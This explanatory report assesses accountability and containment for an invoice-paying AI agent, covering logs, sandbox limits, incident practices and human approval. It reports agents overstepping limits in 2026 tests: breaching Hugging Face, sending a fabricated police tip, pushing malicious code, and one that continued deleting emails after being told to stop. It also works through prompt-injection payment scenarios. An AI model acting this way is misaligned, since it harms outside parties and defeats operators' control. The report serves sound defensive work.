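If hidden text makes the agent request a payment of 1,450 euros to account 93, and the company has no rule on which accounts the agent can pay, every signature on that payment will be valid. In guidance published in May 2026, six national cyber agencies warned that a tricked agent acting under a trusted identity produces logs that look legitimate, which delays detection (Zuplo, *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*).

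The signatures do not show that the manager wanted this payment, because she authorised a type of payment that morning and never saw the invoice. Even if she had approved the payment individually, her signature would cover only the data the software sent for signing, which may differ from what she saw on the screen or understood. According to NIST, people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

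For some signature methods, cryptographers can prove that forging a signature is as hard as solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Such a proof does not cover a stolen key or a payment service that skips the signature check. The company should therefore record the claim "No payment goes out without a valid token" as enforced rather than proved.

### A log that reveals later changes

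A hash function turns any text into a short code, and with a good one, nobody knows how to find two texts that have the same code. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

```
h(n) = H( h(n−1), entry(n) )
```

Suppose an employee wants to blame the supplier register for the payment to account 93. He changes the log so that the register appears to have returned 93 instead of 07. The codes in this example are shorter than real ones:

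| Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Register returned account 07 (changed to 93) | a41c | 5e08 |
| Agent requested payment to account 93 | 9b27 | c3d0 |
| Bank confirmed payment | 77f2 | 1aa9 |

An auditor who has a copy of the code 77f2 will notice the change. Without an outside copy, the employee could recalculate all three codes and present a log that looks intact. The company could therefore send the latest code to an outside auditor every hour. An employee could still alter entries made since the last code was sent without anyone noticing, and the auditor could not work out the original entry from a mismatch.

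The chain also cannot reveal an event that the harness never logged. Tripathi and colleagues treat complete evidence as a condition for carrying out an action. The payment service could apply this by writing the log entry first and refusing to pay if the write fails. In the researchers' own evaluation, their runtime reached 98.6% audit completeness, so some evidence was still missing.

An entry for a payment should include the token, the amount, the account, the approver, and the versions of the model and the payment rules. Without the version of the rules, a reviewer might judge an old payment by a rule that the company introduced later.

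| Mechanism | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Someone with access to the agent's key signed this request | Whether an attacker had stolen the key or steered the model |
| Delegation token | The authorisation server granted these limits, and nobody has altered them | Whether the manager wanted this payment |
| Hash chain with an outside copy | Nobody has changed the entries that the copy covers | Whether the entries were true and complete when the harness wrote them |

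### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If one of the agent's tools could edit the log, a hidden instruction could make the agent remove an entry before the next code went to the auditor. The log should therefore run as a separate service with its own credentials. The harness may add entries but not change or delete them, and none of the agent's tools should have access to the service.

This doesn't help if an attacker takes over the harness and makes it write false entries. The company can compare the harness's log with records made by the systems that received the requests, such as the payment service and the bank. The TechRadar article recommends relying on those records. They are especially useful when a vendor hosts the agent, because the vendor then holds the trace but the company still has its own payment log.

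A log that nobody can change conflicts with the duty to delete personal data, such as the note about a supplier contact's sick leave. The company can keep the note outside the chain and log only a hash of the note combined with a long random number. Once it deletes the note and the number, it can still verify the chain, but nobody can work out from the hash what the note said. Deletion also means that nobody can use the note as evidence, so the company could keep amounts, accounts and approvals for as long as anyone might dispute a payment, and delete free text sooner.

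### How far standards and products have come

NIST is still working out how to apply identity standards to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. The proposed project would begin with agents inside enterprises and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would help the invoice company manage its own agent, but not verify a supplier's agent that asks about a payment.

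In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed up with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent must have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for identity standards, had also told NIST that agents need more detailed answers from identity systems than those systems can yet give.

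In September, NIST (2026) completed some of the groundwork by finalising guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The agent project was still collecting comments in November. It is now listed as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* because US agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI. Buyers can't yet hold vendors to a finished guide, but they can ask whether a product gives each agent separate, short-lived credentials.

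Agents that visit other organisations' websites need an identity that those organisations can check. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 products that signed its web requests, using the HTTP Message Signatures standard. A website can check the signature against OpenAI's published key. This confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who the user was or what they had asked for. Seven products published stable identifiers and network addresses, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Other products may have adopted signing since the Index was compiled.

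Developers may have little reason to identify their agents if websites respond by blocking them. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity has defended ignoring websites' rules for automated visitors by arguing that its assistant works just like a human one. That argument has some force when the agent only reads a page for its user, but it is weaker for purchases, because a shop investigating a disputed order needs to know whether a person or an agent placed it.

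### One wrong payment and four parties

Suppose the 4,800-euro payment happened before the company added the account rule. It needed an approval code because it was above the 2,000-euro limit. Hidden text led the model to use account 93, and the agent asked an employee for approval. Her screen showed the supplier's name, the amount and the words "details verified". She entered the code, and the bank sent the money.

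| Party | Contribution to the loss | Evidence | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model followed the hidden text | Saved context and model version | The documentation warned of such attacks |
| Platform vendor | The approval screen left out the account number | The data sent to the screen | The customer could have added the field |
| Company | It had not required payments to go to the registered account | History of the payment settings | The vendor sold the agent as ready to make payments |
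| Approving employee | She approved without checking the account | Her code and the time | The screen did not show the account |

Good records could show what each of the four contributed, but not how to divide the loss. Any of the four could have prevented the payment, so that test does not settle the division either. The company could have prevented it most easily, because the account rule is a single comparison. That is a good argument for the company to bear most of the loss, but its contracts or the law may divide it differently. The agent itself has no money to compensate anyone.

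Technical standards have the same limit. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards can define what evidence an agent must leave, but not who has to comply or what penalties follow a failure.

The company can settle part of this before anything goes wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, another opinion article, recommends a named owner and an approval record for every agent. The company's contracts can state which vendor pays for which kind of failure. The approval screen should show everything the company expects the employee to check. Otherwise, she may get the blame simply because hers is the only person's name in the log.

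If a contract assigns the loss to a vendor, compensation is delegated, and the company should check that the vendor can pay. If no contract or internal rule covers compensation, the company should record it as unaddressed, even if its logs are complete.

### When several agents contribute

Suppose one agent reads an invoice, three others check it, and the system pays if at least two of the checkers approve. All three approve a forged invoice. The payment would still have happened if only one of them had objected, so an investigator who asks whether each checker's mistake was necessary for the payment would clear all three. The fault may lie in how the company designed the group, for example by running all three checkers on the same model.

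An investigator can at least use a log to see how a mistake spread. If every message has an identifier, and each agent's entry lists the messages it had received, the investigator can trace a wrong account number from the payment back to the agent that introduced it. This works only for channels the log covers. According to the Infosecurity Magazine article, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation in July, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

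Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within one task. If the invoice agent pays bills for two departments in one run, a token for the whole run would not show which department authorised which payment, so each payment needs its own token.

The actions of agents from different companies are recorded in separate logs. If a supplier's agent sends the wrong amount and the supplier later denies it, the invoice company's log is only one side's account. A signature on the message would show that it came from the supplier's system, but not whether the supplier's staff or software made the mistake.

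### How long affected organisations waited

The same records matter when an outside organisation needs to find out what someone else's agent did to it. Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside organisations during training or testing. The TechRadar and Infosecurity Magazine articles report these intervals:

| Affected organisation | What happened first | What happened later | Interval |
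|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July | 4 days |
| Services Australia | An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June | The agency was notified on 10 September | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police | An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip on 18 July | The tip came to light | 72 days |
| Three companies | Google's Gemini breached their systems in May | Google confirmed the breach | About 4 months |

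Both articles report the developers' statements secondhand, and the intervals measure different things. The tip went undetected for the 72 days, so that interval doesn't show that Anthropic knew about it and kept quiet. The 84 days may likewise include weeks in which OpenAI had not noticed the access. Judging how promptly a developer gave notice also requires the date it discovered the incident.

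The whole interval matters to the affected organisation because its own evidence may expire before the interval ends. According to the TechRadar article, companies typically keep logs for 90 days. With 90-day retention, Services Australia would have had six days left to save its records of the access, and the companies that Gemini breached would already have lost theirs.

On 16 October, US agencies published voluntary practices for such incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The practices advise developers to notify affected parties. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so it is not by itself a "control incident". The payment to account 93 would therefore fall outside the definition, even though the money was gone.

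The invoice company should require the vendor, in its own contracts, to report a problem within a set time of discovering it and to preserve the relevant logs. The company may also have to notify others. If its agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the company needs a record of outgoing messages to find out whose details the agent sent and to whom.

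## Assess what is left to the deployment environment

A vendor's promise to report incidents helps only after an agent has reached something it should not have. The company can limit in advance what the invoice agent can reach, through controls on the machine it runs on, on the surrounding network and at the bank. The model doesn't apply these limits, so they don't depend on its behaviour. But someone has to set them up, and only nine of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index document a sandbox or similar isolation. The company should therefore record each limit as delegated until someone has tested it, and only then as enforced.

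### Six limits and how to test them

Process isolation relies on the operating system to keep running programs apart. A virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, has its own operating system, so a flaw in that system alone doesn't expose the other programs on the real computer. The table lists five more limits.

| Limit | For the invoice agent | Assumption | Test that would show it failing |
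|---|---|---|---|
| Process or virtual-machine isolation | The agent runs in a virtual machine of its own | The software separating the machines has no exploitable flaw | A program inside the machine tries to read a marker file on the real computer |
| File permissions | The agent can open only its own working files | Its account has no administrator rights, and no shared folder holds confidential files | A tester logs in as the agent and tries to open the payroll file |
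| Network limits | The agent can reach only the mail server, order database, supplier register and payment service | All traffic passes through the firewall, and no permitted service forwards requests elsewhere | A program inside the machine tries to contact a test website that the company runs |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | A separate service adds the payment password to the agent's requests | No copy of the password reaches the sandbox | A tester puts a dummy password in the service and searches the sandbox for it |
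| Spending limit at the bank | At most 20,000 euros a day leave the agent's account | The limit is active, covers every type of payment, and the agent can use no other account | A tester sends more than 20,000 euros to the company's own second account |
| Reversible operations | Payments wait 24 hours before the bank sends them | Someone notices a mistake in time and can cancel the payment | A tester queues a false payment to the second account and waits to see whether staff cancel it |

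A passed test shows only that one route was blocked at the time, so the company should test other routes and repeat the tests whenever the configuration changes.

The same kind of limit can be strong or weak. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a draft scale from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for a structural limit. A limit scores 1 if the program inside can ignore it, 2 if only an operator can change it, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can undo it once applied. The invoice agent's network limit would score 1 if it were a setting that programs can ignore, and 2 if it were a firewall outside the virtual machine. The scale measures only how hard a limit is to get around, so a firewall that allows the wrong address would still score 2.

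The bank's limit is useful because it still applies if the company's own payment service fails. The possible loss also depends on how quickly someone notices:

```
largest loss = daily limit × days until the company stops the agent
```

If the company checks its bank statement once a week, it could lose 140,000 euros. Checking every evening, and stopping the agent at once when something is wrong, would reduce the possible loss to 20,000 euros.

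Reversibility depends on people in the same way, since a 24-hour hold doesn't help if nobody checks the queue. Some actions are also easier to reverse than others. The company can restore an old copy of the supplier register, but it can't take back bank details emailed to a stranger.

Stopping the agent may not stop everything it has started. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because agents can act through connected services. If the invoice agent has already queued twelve payments, the bank will still send them after the virtual machine shuts down. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing for this by listing every credential an agent holds and deciding what the company can isolate without halting its business.

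### Harm through a permitted channel

Some agents can work with almost no outside access. According to OpenAI (2025), its coding agent Codex ran at launch in a container, a closed-off environment that already held the user's code, and internet access ended before the agent began work. The invoice agent could not work this way because it has to receive email and send money.

Suppose the company has set up the virtual machine and the network limits perfectly but has not yet written any rules for payments or emails. Hidden text in an invoice might make the agent attempt any of these actions:

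| Attempted action | Result | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Read payroll files on another machine | Blocked | The network limits |
| Upload the supplier register to a website | Blocked | The network limits |
| Email a supplier's bank details to a stranger | The email goes out through the mail server | A check on recipients and content |
| Pay 1,450 euros to account 93 | The money goes out through the payment service | The account rule |

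The isolation works as designed in all four cases. The last two actions use channels the company had to open, and a network limit that allows payments to the right supplier also allows them to the wrong one. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that permission to use a tool does not authorise every use of it. For instance, a company may let a purchasing agent compare offers without letting it place an order.

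Isolation still makes the remaining work manageable. The company can examine the four permitted services and write rules for each, instead of considering everything an agent might do on the internet.

### What happened in the laboratories' tests

In 2026, several AI developers and one government institute disclosed that agents had reached external systems during training or testing. The agents were not ordinary products in everyday use, and in some tests staff had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards.

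The table draws on the organisations' statements and three articles: SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government.

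| Setting | What the organisation thought was isolated | What was not isolated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal cyber test, July | The test environment | A software flaw let agents reach the internet, and from there Hugging Face | Stricter isolation, fewer connections and continuous monitoring |
| Outside evaluators' tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, from April | Simulated networks without internet access | The test machines were connected to the internet | Irregular, one of the evaluators, fixed the fault and worked on revalidating its environments |
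| AISI's cyber test, July | AISI's own systems, which the agents did not break into | The internet, which AISI had left open on purpose | Internet access is no longer standard, and AISI added network isolation and live monitoring |
| OpenAI's training run, September | The training environment | A wrong setting gave an agent limited internet access | A pause, then training without live internet access |

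In the July test, OpenAI ran its models without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside the sandbox. A single flaw in the sandbox was therefore enough to expose outsiders to models with little else restraining them. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it dropped the account rule because its agent runs in a secure virtual machine. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to SC Media. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says OpenAI took several days to notice.

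After that incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the organisations it was able to contact had not noticed anything. Many of the runs may have had no route to the internet, so the risk in runs that did may be higher than one in 47,000.

In a separate test by Irregular, an OpenAI model was told it had no internet access, but it did. The model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target. Irregular said its customers' disclosures all traced back to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. An agent's instructions are not evidence about its network, so someone has to test the connection from inside.

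Other developers made similar disclosures. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Google's breach of three companies also happened during a cyber test and that a Meta model hacked one company. A TechRadar article by Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 disclosed incidents at four developers between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The co-founder's own estimate is over 80, which is harder to check.

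AISI's case is the closest to the invoice agent's. Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* reports that the institute ran one test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between them against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* stresses that these agents did not escape from their sandbox. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems, but the agents could still harm outsiders through the open internet connection.

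AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm from the incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 runs that went beyond the test were by Claude Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs in total (21%). This rate doesn't show how often a product would do so, because AISI had chosen a hacking task, allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards.

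### What the repairs revealed

After July, OpenAI cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept a few for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had its own agents attack the environment. They found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also found flaws in the virtual machines, which OpenAI disclosed and fixed. The invoice company's harness may have a similar connection if it sends traces to an outside vendor, and the company should count it as a fifth permitted service.

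OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, using stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. It now requires the boundary to hold even when agents make "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. This is a much better standard than relying on an agent to stay inside, but even if the boundary withstands attacks by OpenAI's current models, a more capable one might breach it.

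The incidents have led to disagreement about how much improving sandboxes would help. Coder's chief executive argues that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The wrong setting in September and the connected test machines support the view that many failures are ordinary configuration mistakes. But the flaws in the virtual machines were previously unknown, so careful configuration might not have been enough. AISI's sandbox also worked as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

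Isolation also burdens developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that disconnecting data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI has since disconnected its training cluster, and Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier, so the burden was evidently not prohibitive for either company. A smaller developer might find this harder to manage.

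A closed test can also underestimate what an agent can do. Diario TI describes a proposal by Ava Callegari to open tests in stages, starting with simulated networks, then allowing approved destinations with decoy data, and allowing real outside systems only in exceptional cases. The invoice company could start with a dummy payment service, then let the agent send one-euro payments between the company's own accounts, and only then allow payments to suppliers.

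Testers sometimes discover a wrong setting months later, so SC Media recommends recording the environment and configuration used in every evaluation. If an invoice company discovers in March that its firewall has been open since January, it can use the record to work out which emails the agent handled in that time.

### The scientists' letter

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for stronger containment of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* puts the number at 463 and quotes the three main recommendations:

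- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately and at first keep the models off outside networks by default, which is called air gapping.
- An international body should set standards for alignment and for containment methods that allow more outside access than air gapping does, and should keep a record of failures.
- Organisations should report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

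The letter warns that without changes, such incidents will continue and do far more damage to critical infrastructure. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories consider voluntary industry commitments insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. Either view supports containment, because an engineering failure that lets an agent into another company's systems is a good reason for better engineering.

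For the invoice company, the second recommendation matters more than the first. Its rented model may well be capable of cyberattacks, but an air-gapped agent could not receive or pay invoices. The company needs a standard for containing agents that have some outside access, which the proposed body would write. According to an opinion article in Observer, countries are unlikely to agree on a substantive approach quickly. The article recommends that companies meanwhile check the permissions they grant and expand them only for tasks that someone has independently tested, in proportion to the harm a failure could cause. The invoice company could begin with a limit of 200 euros per payment and raise it to 2,000 once the agent has passed its tests.

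### The practices on control incidents

On 16 October, three days after the letter, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a set of voluntary practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said the document is aimed particularly at organisations working with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards.

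The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions, according to National Law Review. If the invoice agent split a 5,700-euro invoice into three payments to avoid the approval limit, without instructions from the company or an attacker, this could count as a control incident.

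The ten practices cover five stages. Although the invoice company is not the main audience, it could adapt one from each stage:

| Stage | Recommended practice | The invoice company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents minimal access and, where possible, use each machine only once | Start a new virtual machine for every email |
| Detect | Place canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm, to catch agents outside their boundary | Leave a false bank password in a folder the agent should not be able to open |
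| Respond | Shut down the affected run automatically and preserve the evidence | Stop the agent, cancel its queued payments and save a copy of the machine |
| Recover | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the email with account 93 against a dummy payment service |
| Report | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised | Tell a supplier if the agent has disclosed its bank details |

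The practices also call for controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. This assumption is reasonable for unreleased models in cyber tests. Even if it seems excessive for an agent that reads invoices, starting a new virtual machine for each email costs little and removes anything an earlier email left behind. The agencies recommend testing controls with AI agents only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, so the company should disconnect the bank before such tests.

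### What the practices offer affected outsiders

In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder criticises the practices for overlooking the organisations that agents have harmed. None of them was training or evaluating an agent at the time of the incident, so none belonged to the document's main audience. The co-founder also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the harness, the machine and the network, but not the identities and access tokens that agents use to act on other organisations' systems.

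The practices do include some measures for outsiders. Developers are expected to notify even third parties that were not an agent's final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those affected. The criticism is stronger on what an affected organisation should do next. Under the practices, a developer should revoke the credentials it controls, but an agent may also have obtained access that only the affected organisation can cancel. This gap is real, though Mitiga has an interest in drawing attention to it because it sells security services.

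If a software vendor's agent broke into the invoice company's supplier register during a test and changed an account number, the vendor, following the practices, would tell the company what had happened and revoke its agent's credentials. The company would then have to compare the register with a saved copy, look for accounts or access rights that the vendor's agent had created, and hold all payments to the affected suppliers. It would also need a security contact that the vendor could find, because the invoice agent might be the first to read a warning sent to the general mailbox.

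NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is also considering a separate part of its general incident guide for malfunctions and other unintended actions, which could cover an agent paying the wrong supplier without a security breach.

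## Assess what is left to human oversight

With the measures so far in place, the invoice company's clerk still approves payments above 2,000 euros, handles invoices that fit no rule, answers suppliers' unusual questions and checks the payment queue during the 24-hour hold. An assessor can rely on this work only if the clerk has the information, knowledge and time to do it.

### Before, during and after an action

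A person can approve an action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. Each form makes different demands on the clerk:

| Form | What the clerk must see | What the clerk must understand | What the clerk must have time to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | The exact account, amount and order, next to the company's own records | Whether the company owes this money | Compare them while the payment waits |
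| Watching and interrupting | Each tool call as it happens | What the agent should do next | Stop the agent before the payment goes out |
| Reviewing afterwards | The full record and the bank statement | What the right payment would have been | Cancel the payment or recover the money |

The invoice agent may request a payment a second after it looks up the supplier, so a clerk watching it could not read the record and stop the payment in time. Watching suits slower work, or work whose early steps are easy to undo. It also requires a product with controls for live oversight. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, five of the 30 agents offered a mode for this, while two browser agents gave users no easy way to step in during a run. Like the invoice agent, agents on six enterprise platforms could start without any human involvement, for instance when an email arrived.

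Reviewing afterwards prevents a loss only while someone can still reverse the action, as during the 24-hour hold.

People also oversee agents before any work starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who set limits in advance and planned tasks together with the agent. Writing the account rule is this kind of oversight, and it takes none of the clerk's time when an invoice arrives.

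### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval step is no safeguard if the agent can skip it. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that the harness enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions to the agent. In one incident, a safety researcher told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The invoice company's approval code is an enforced checkpoint.

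The next step is to check what the code covers. Dongol compares two designs for an assistant that has private data in its memory. The assistant reads an email, asks its user, Alice, to approve a reply, and then sends the reply.

In the first design, Alice's approval permits the next use of the email tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker's email tells the model to send the private data. If the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the assistant sends it, the message containing the data uses up her approval. The attacker receives the data, and the monitor blocks Alice's reply because no approval is left.

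In the second design, Alice approves the exact recipient and text, so the monitor blocks the injected message unless it matches her reply. If it matches, it is sent one step early, in place of the planned reply. The attacker receives the same message either way, but an attacker who can also measure when it arrives learns whether the private data equals Alice's reply.

Dongol's proofs show what can happen, not how often it does. The invoice company should clearly choose the second design. If a clerk approves 4,800 euros to account 07 and the code is valid for any payment, hidden text could spend it on a payment to account 93. The code should therefore be valid only for one supplier, account, amount and order. The timing leak matters little here, and the company could hide most of it by sending approved payments in one batch each evening. (The fence theorem's method of withdrawing the tools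 altogether would stop the agent from paying at all.)

The proof takes Alice's approval as correct. If the clerk approves account 93 by mistake, exact approval makes sure that the money goes there.

Many products don't ask users to approve each exact action, or show too little for approval to mean much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products where one approval covers a plan or a whole session, and finds that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can hide its effects. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approving a prompt to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. A payment prompt such as "Pay invoice 1107?" is just as uninformative if it omits the account number.

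### How people use these controls

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone does not show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Users look harder at its proposed plans and reject 39% of them, although they may often do so because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

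People oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs correcting.

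This is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how often users catch a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by impatience with a slow or excessive run (17%). Humans were also involved in fewer tool calls on complex tasks (67%), which are harder to check, than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic sells the product, its own model made these classifications, and the data come mainly from programming. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the pressure to deliver, so developers should not treat it as evidence of growing trust.

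*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. Because the study covers only cases where harm occurred, it can't show how often prompts prevented it.

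### Experiments on catching an agent's mistakes

Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so a clerk who is responsible for the company's money may well do better. The company could avoid the worst of the decline by spreading the clerk's approvals over the month instead of saving them for one long sitting.

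Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. They worked under one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
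|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model screens the actions and passes some to the participant | 10 | 54% |
| The participant sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

The model in the second arrangement referred all seven excessive actions to people, who approved 46% of them. Fewer prompts therefore did not lead to better decisions. In the third arrangement, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working. Participants reported having a high level of control under all three arrangements, so a buyer should not accept a satisfaction survey as evidence of effective oversight.

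Some approvals in this experiment were not mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not requested but might have welcomed. Approving a payment to the wrong account is more clearly a mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of lapse in 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was either correct, visibly broken, or defective in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed the defect. In earlier interviews, one person said they started paying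 attention again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The payment to account 93 was a silent defect of this kind, because the approval screen showed "details verified" but no account number. The screen should leave out the agent's verdict, show the register's account beside the requested one, and mark any recent change to the register. Even a better display may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

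### The clerk's workload

If 15% of the agent's 1,000 monthly payments need approval and each takes three minutes, the clerk spends 7.5 hours a month on them:

```
1,000 × 0.15 × 3 minutes = 450 minutes = 7.5 hours
```

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 payments are wrong in ways that no payment rule catches, and that they are spread evenly across large and small invoices. If r is the share of payments that the clerk reviews and d the share of wrong ones that the clerk detects, then:

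```
wrong payments that reach the bank = 20 × (1 − r × d)
```

The table assumes that 5% of payments exceed 5,000 euros, 15% exceed 2,000 and 40% exceed 500. The lowest detection rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers.

| Approval needed above | Hours a month | Wrong payments if d = 90% | If d = 50% | If d = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros | 2.5 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| 2,000 euros | 7.5 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
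| 500 euros | 20 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| 0 euros | 50 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 17.2 |

At the current threshold, even a perfect clerk would let 17 wrong payments through, because the clerk never sees them. Lowering the threshold helps only if the clerk stays attentive. A clerk who reviews every payment and catches 14% of the errors works 50 hours for almost the same result as one who carefully reviews 150 payments in 7.5 hours.

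Counting payments understates the threshold's benefit, because the threshold selects the largest ones. If the three wrong payments above 2,000 euros average 6,000 euros and the other 17 average 500, the total at risk is 26,500 euros. A clerk who catches 90% of the errors above the threshold saves 16,200 euros on average, while one who catches 14% saves about 2,500.

A fraudster who knows the threshold can stay under it by asking for 1,990 euros. The company could therefore also send the clerk a random 5% of the smaller payments, which would take about two more hours a month. This would catch few errors, but it would let the company estimate how many wrong payments are made without review.

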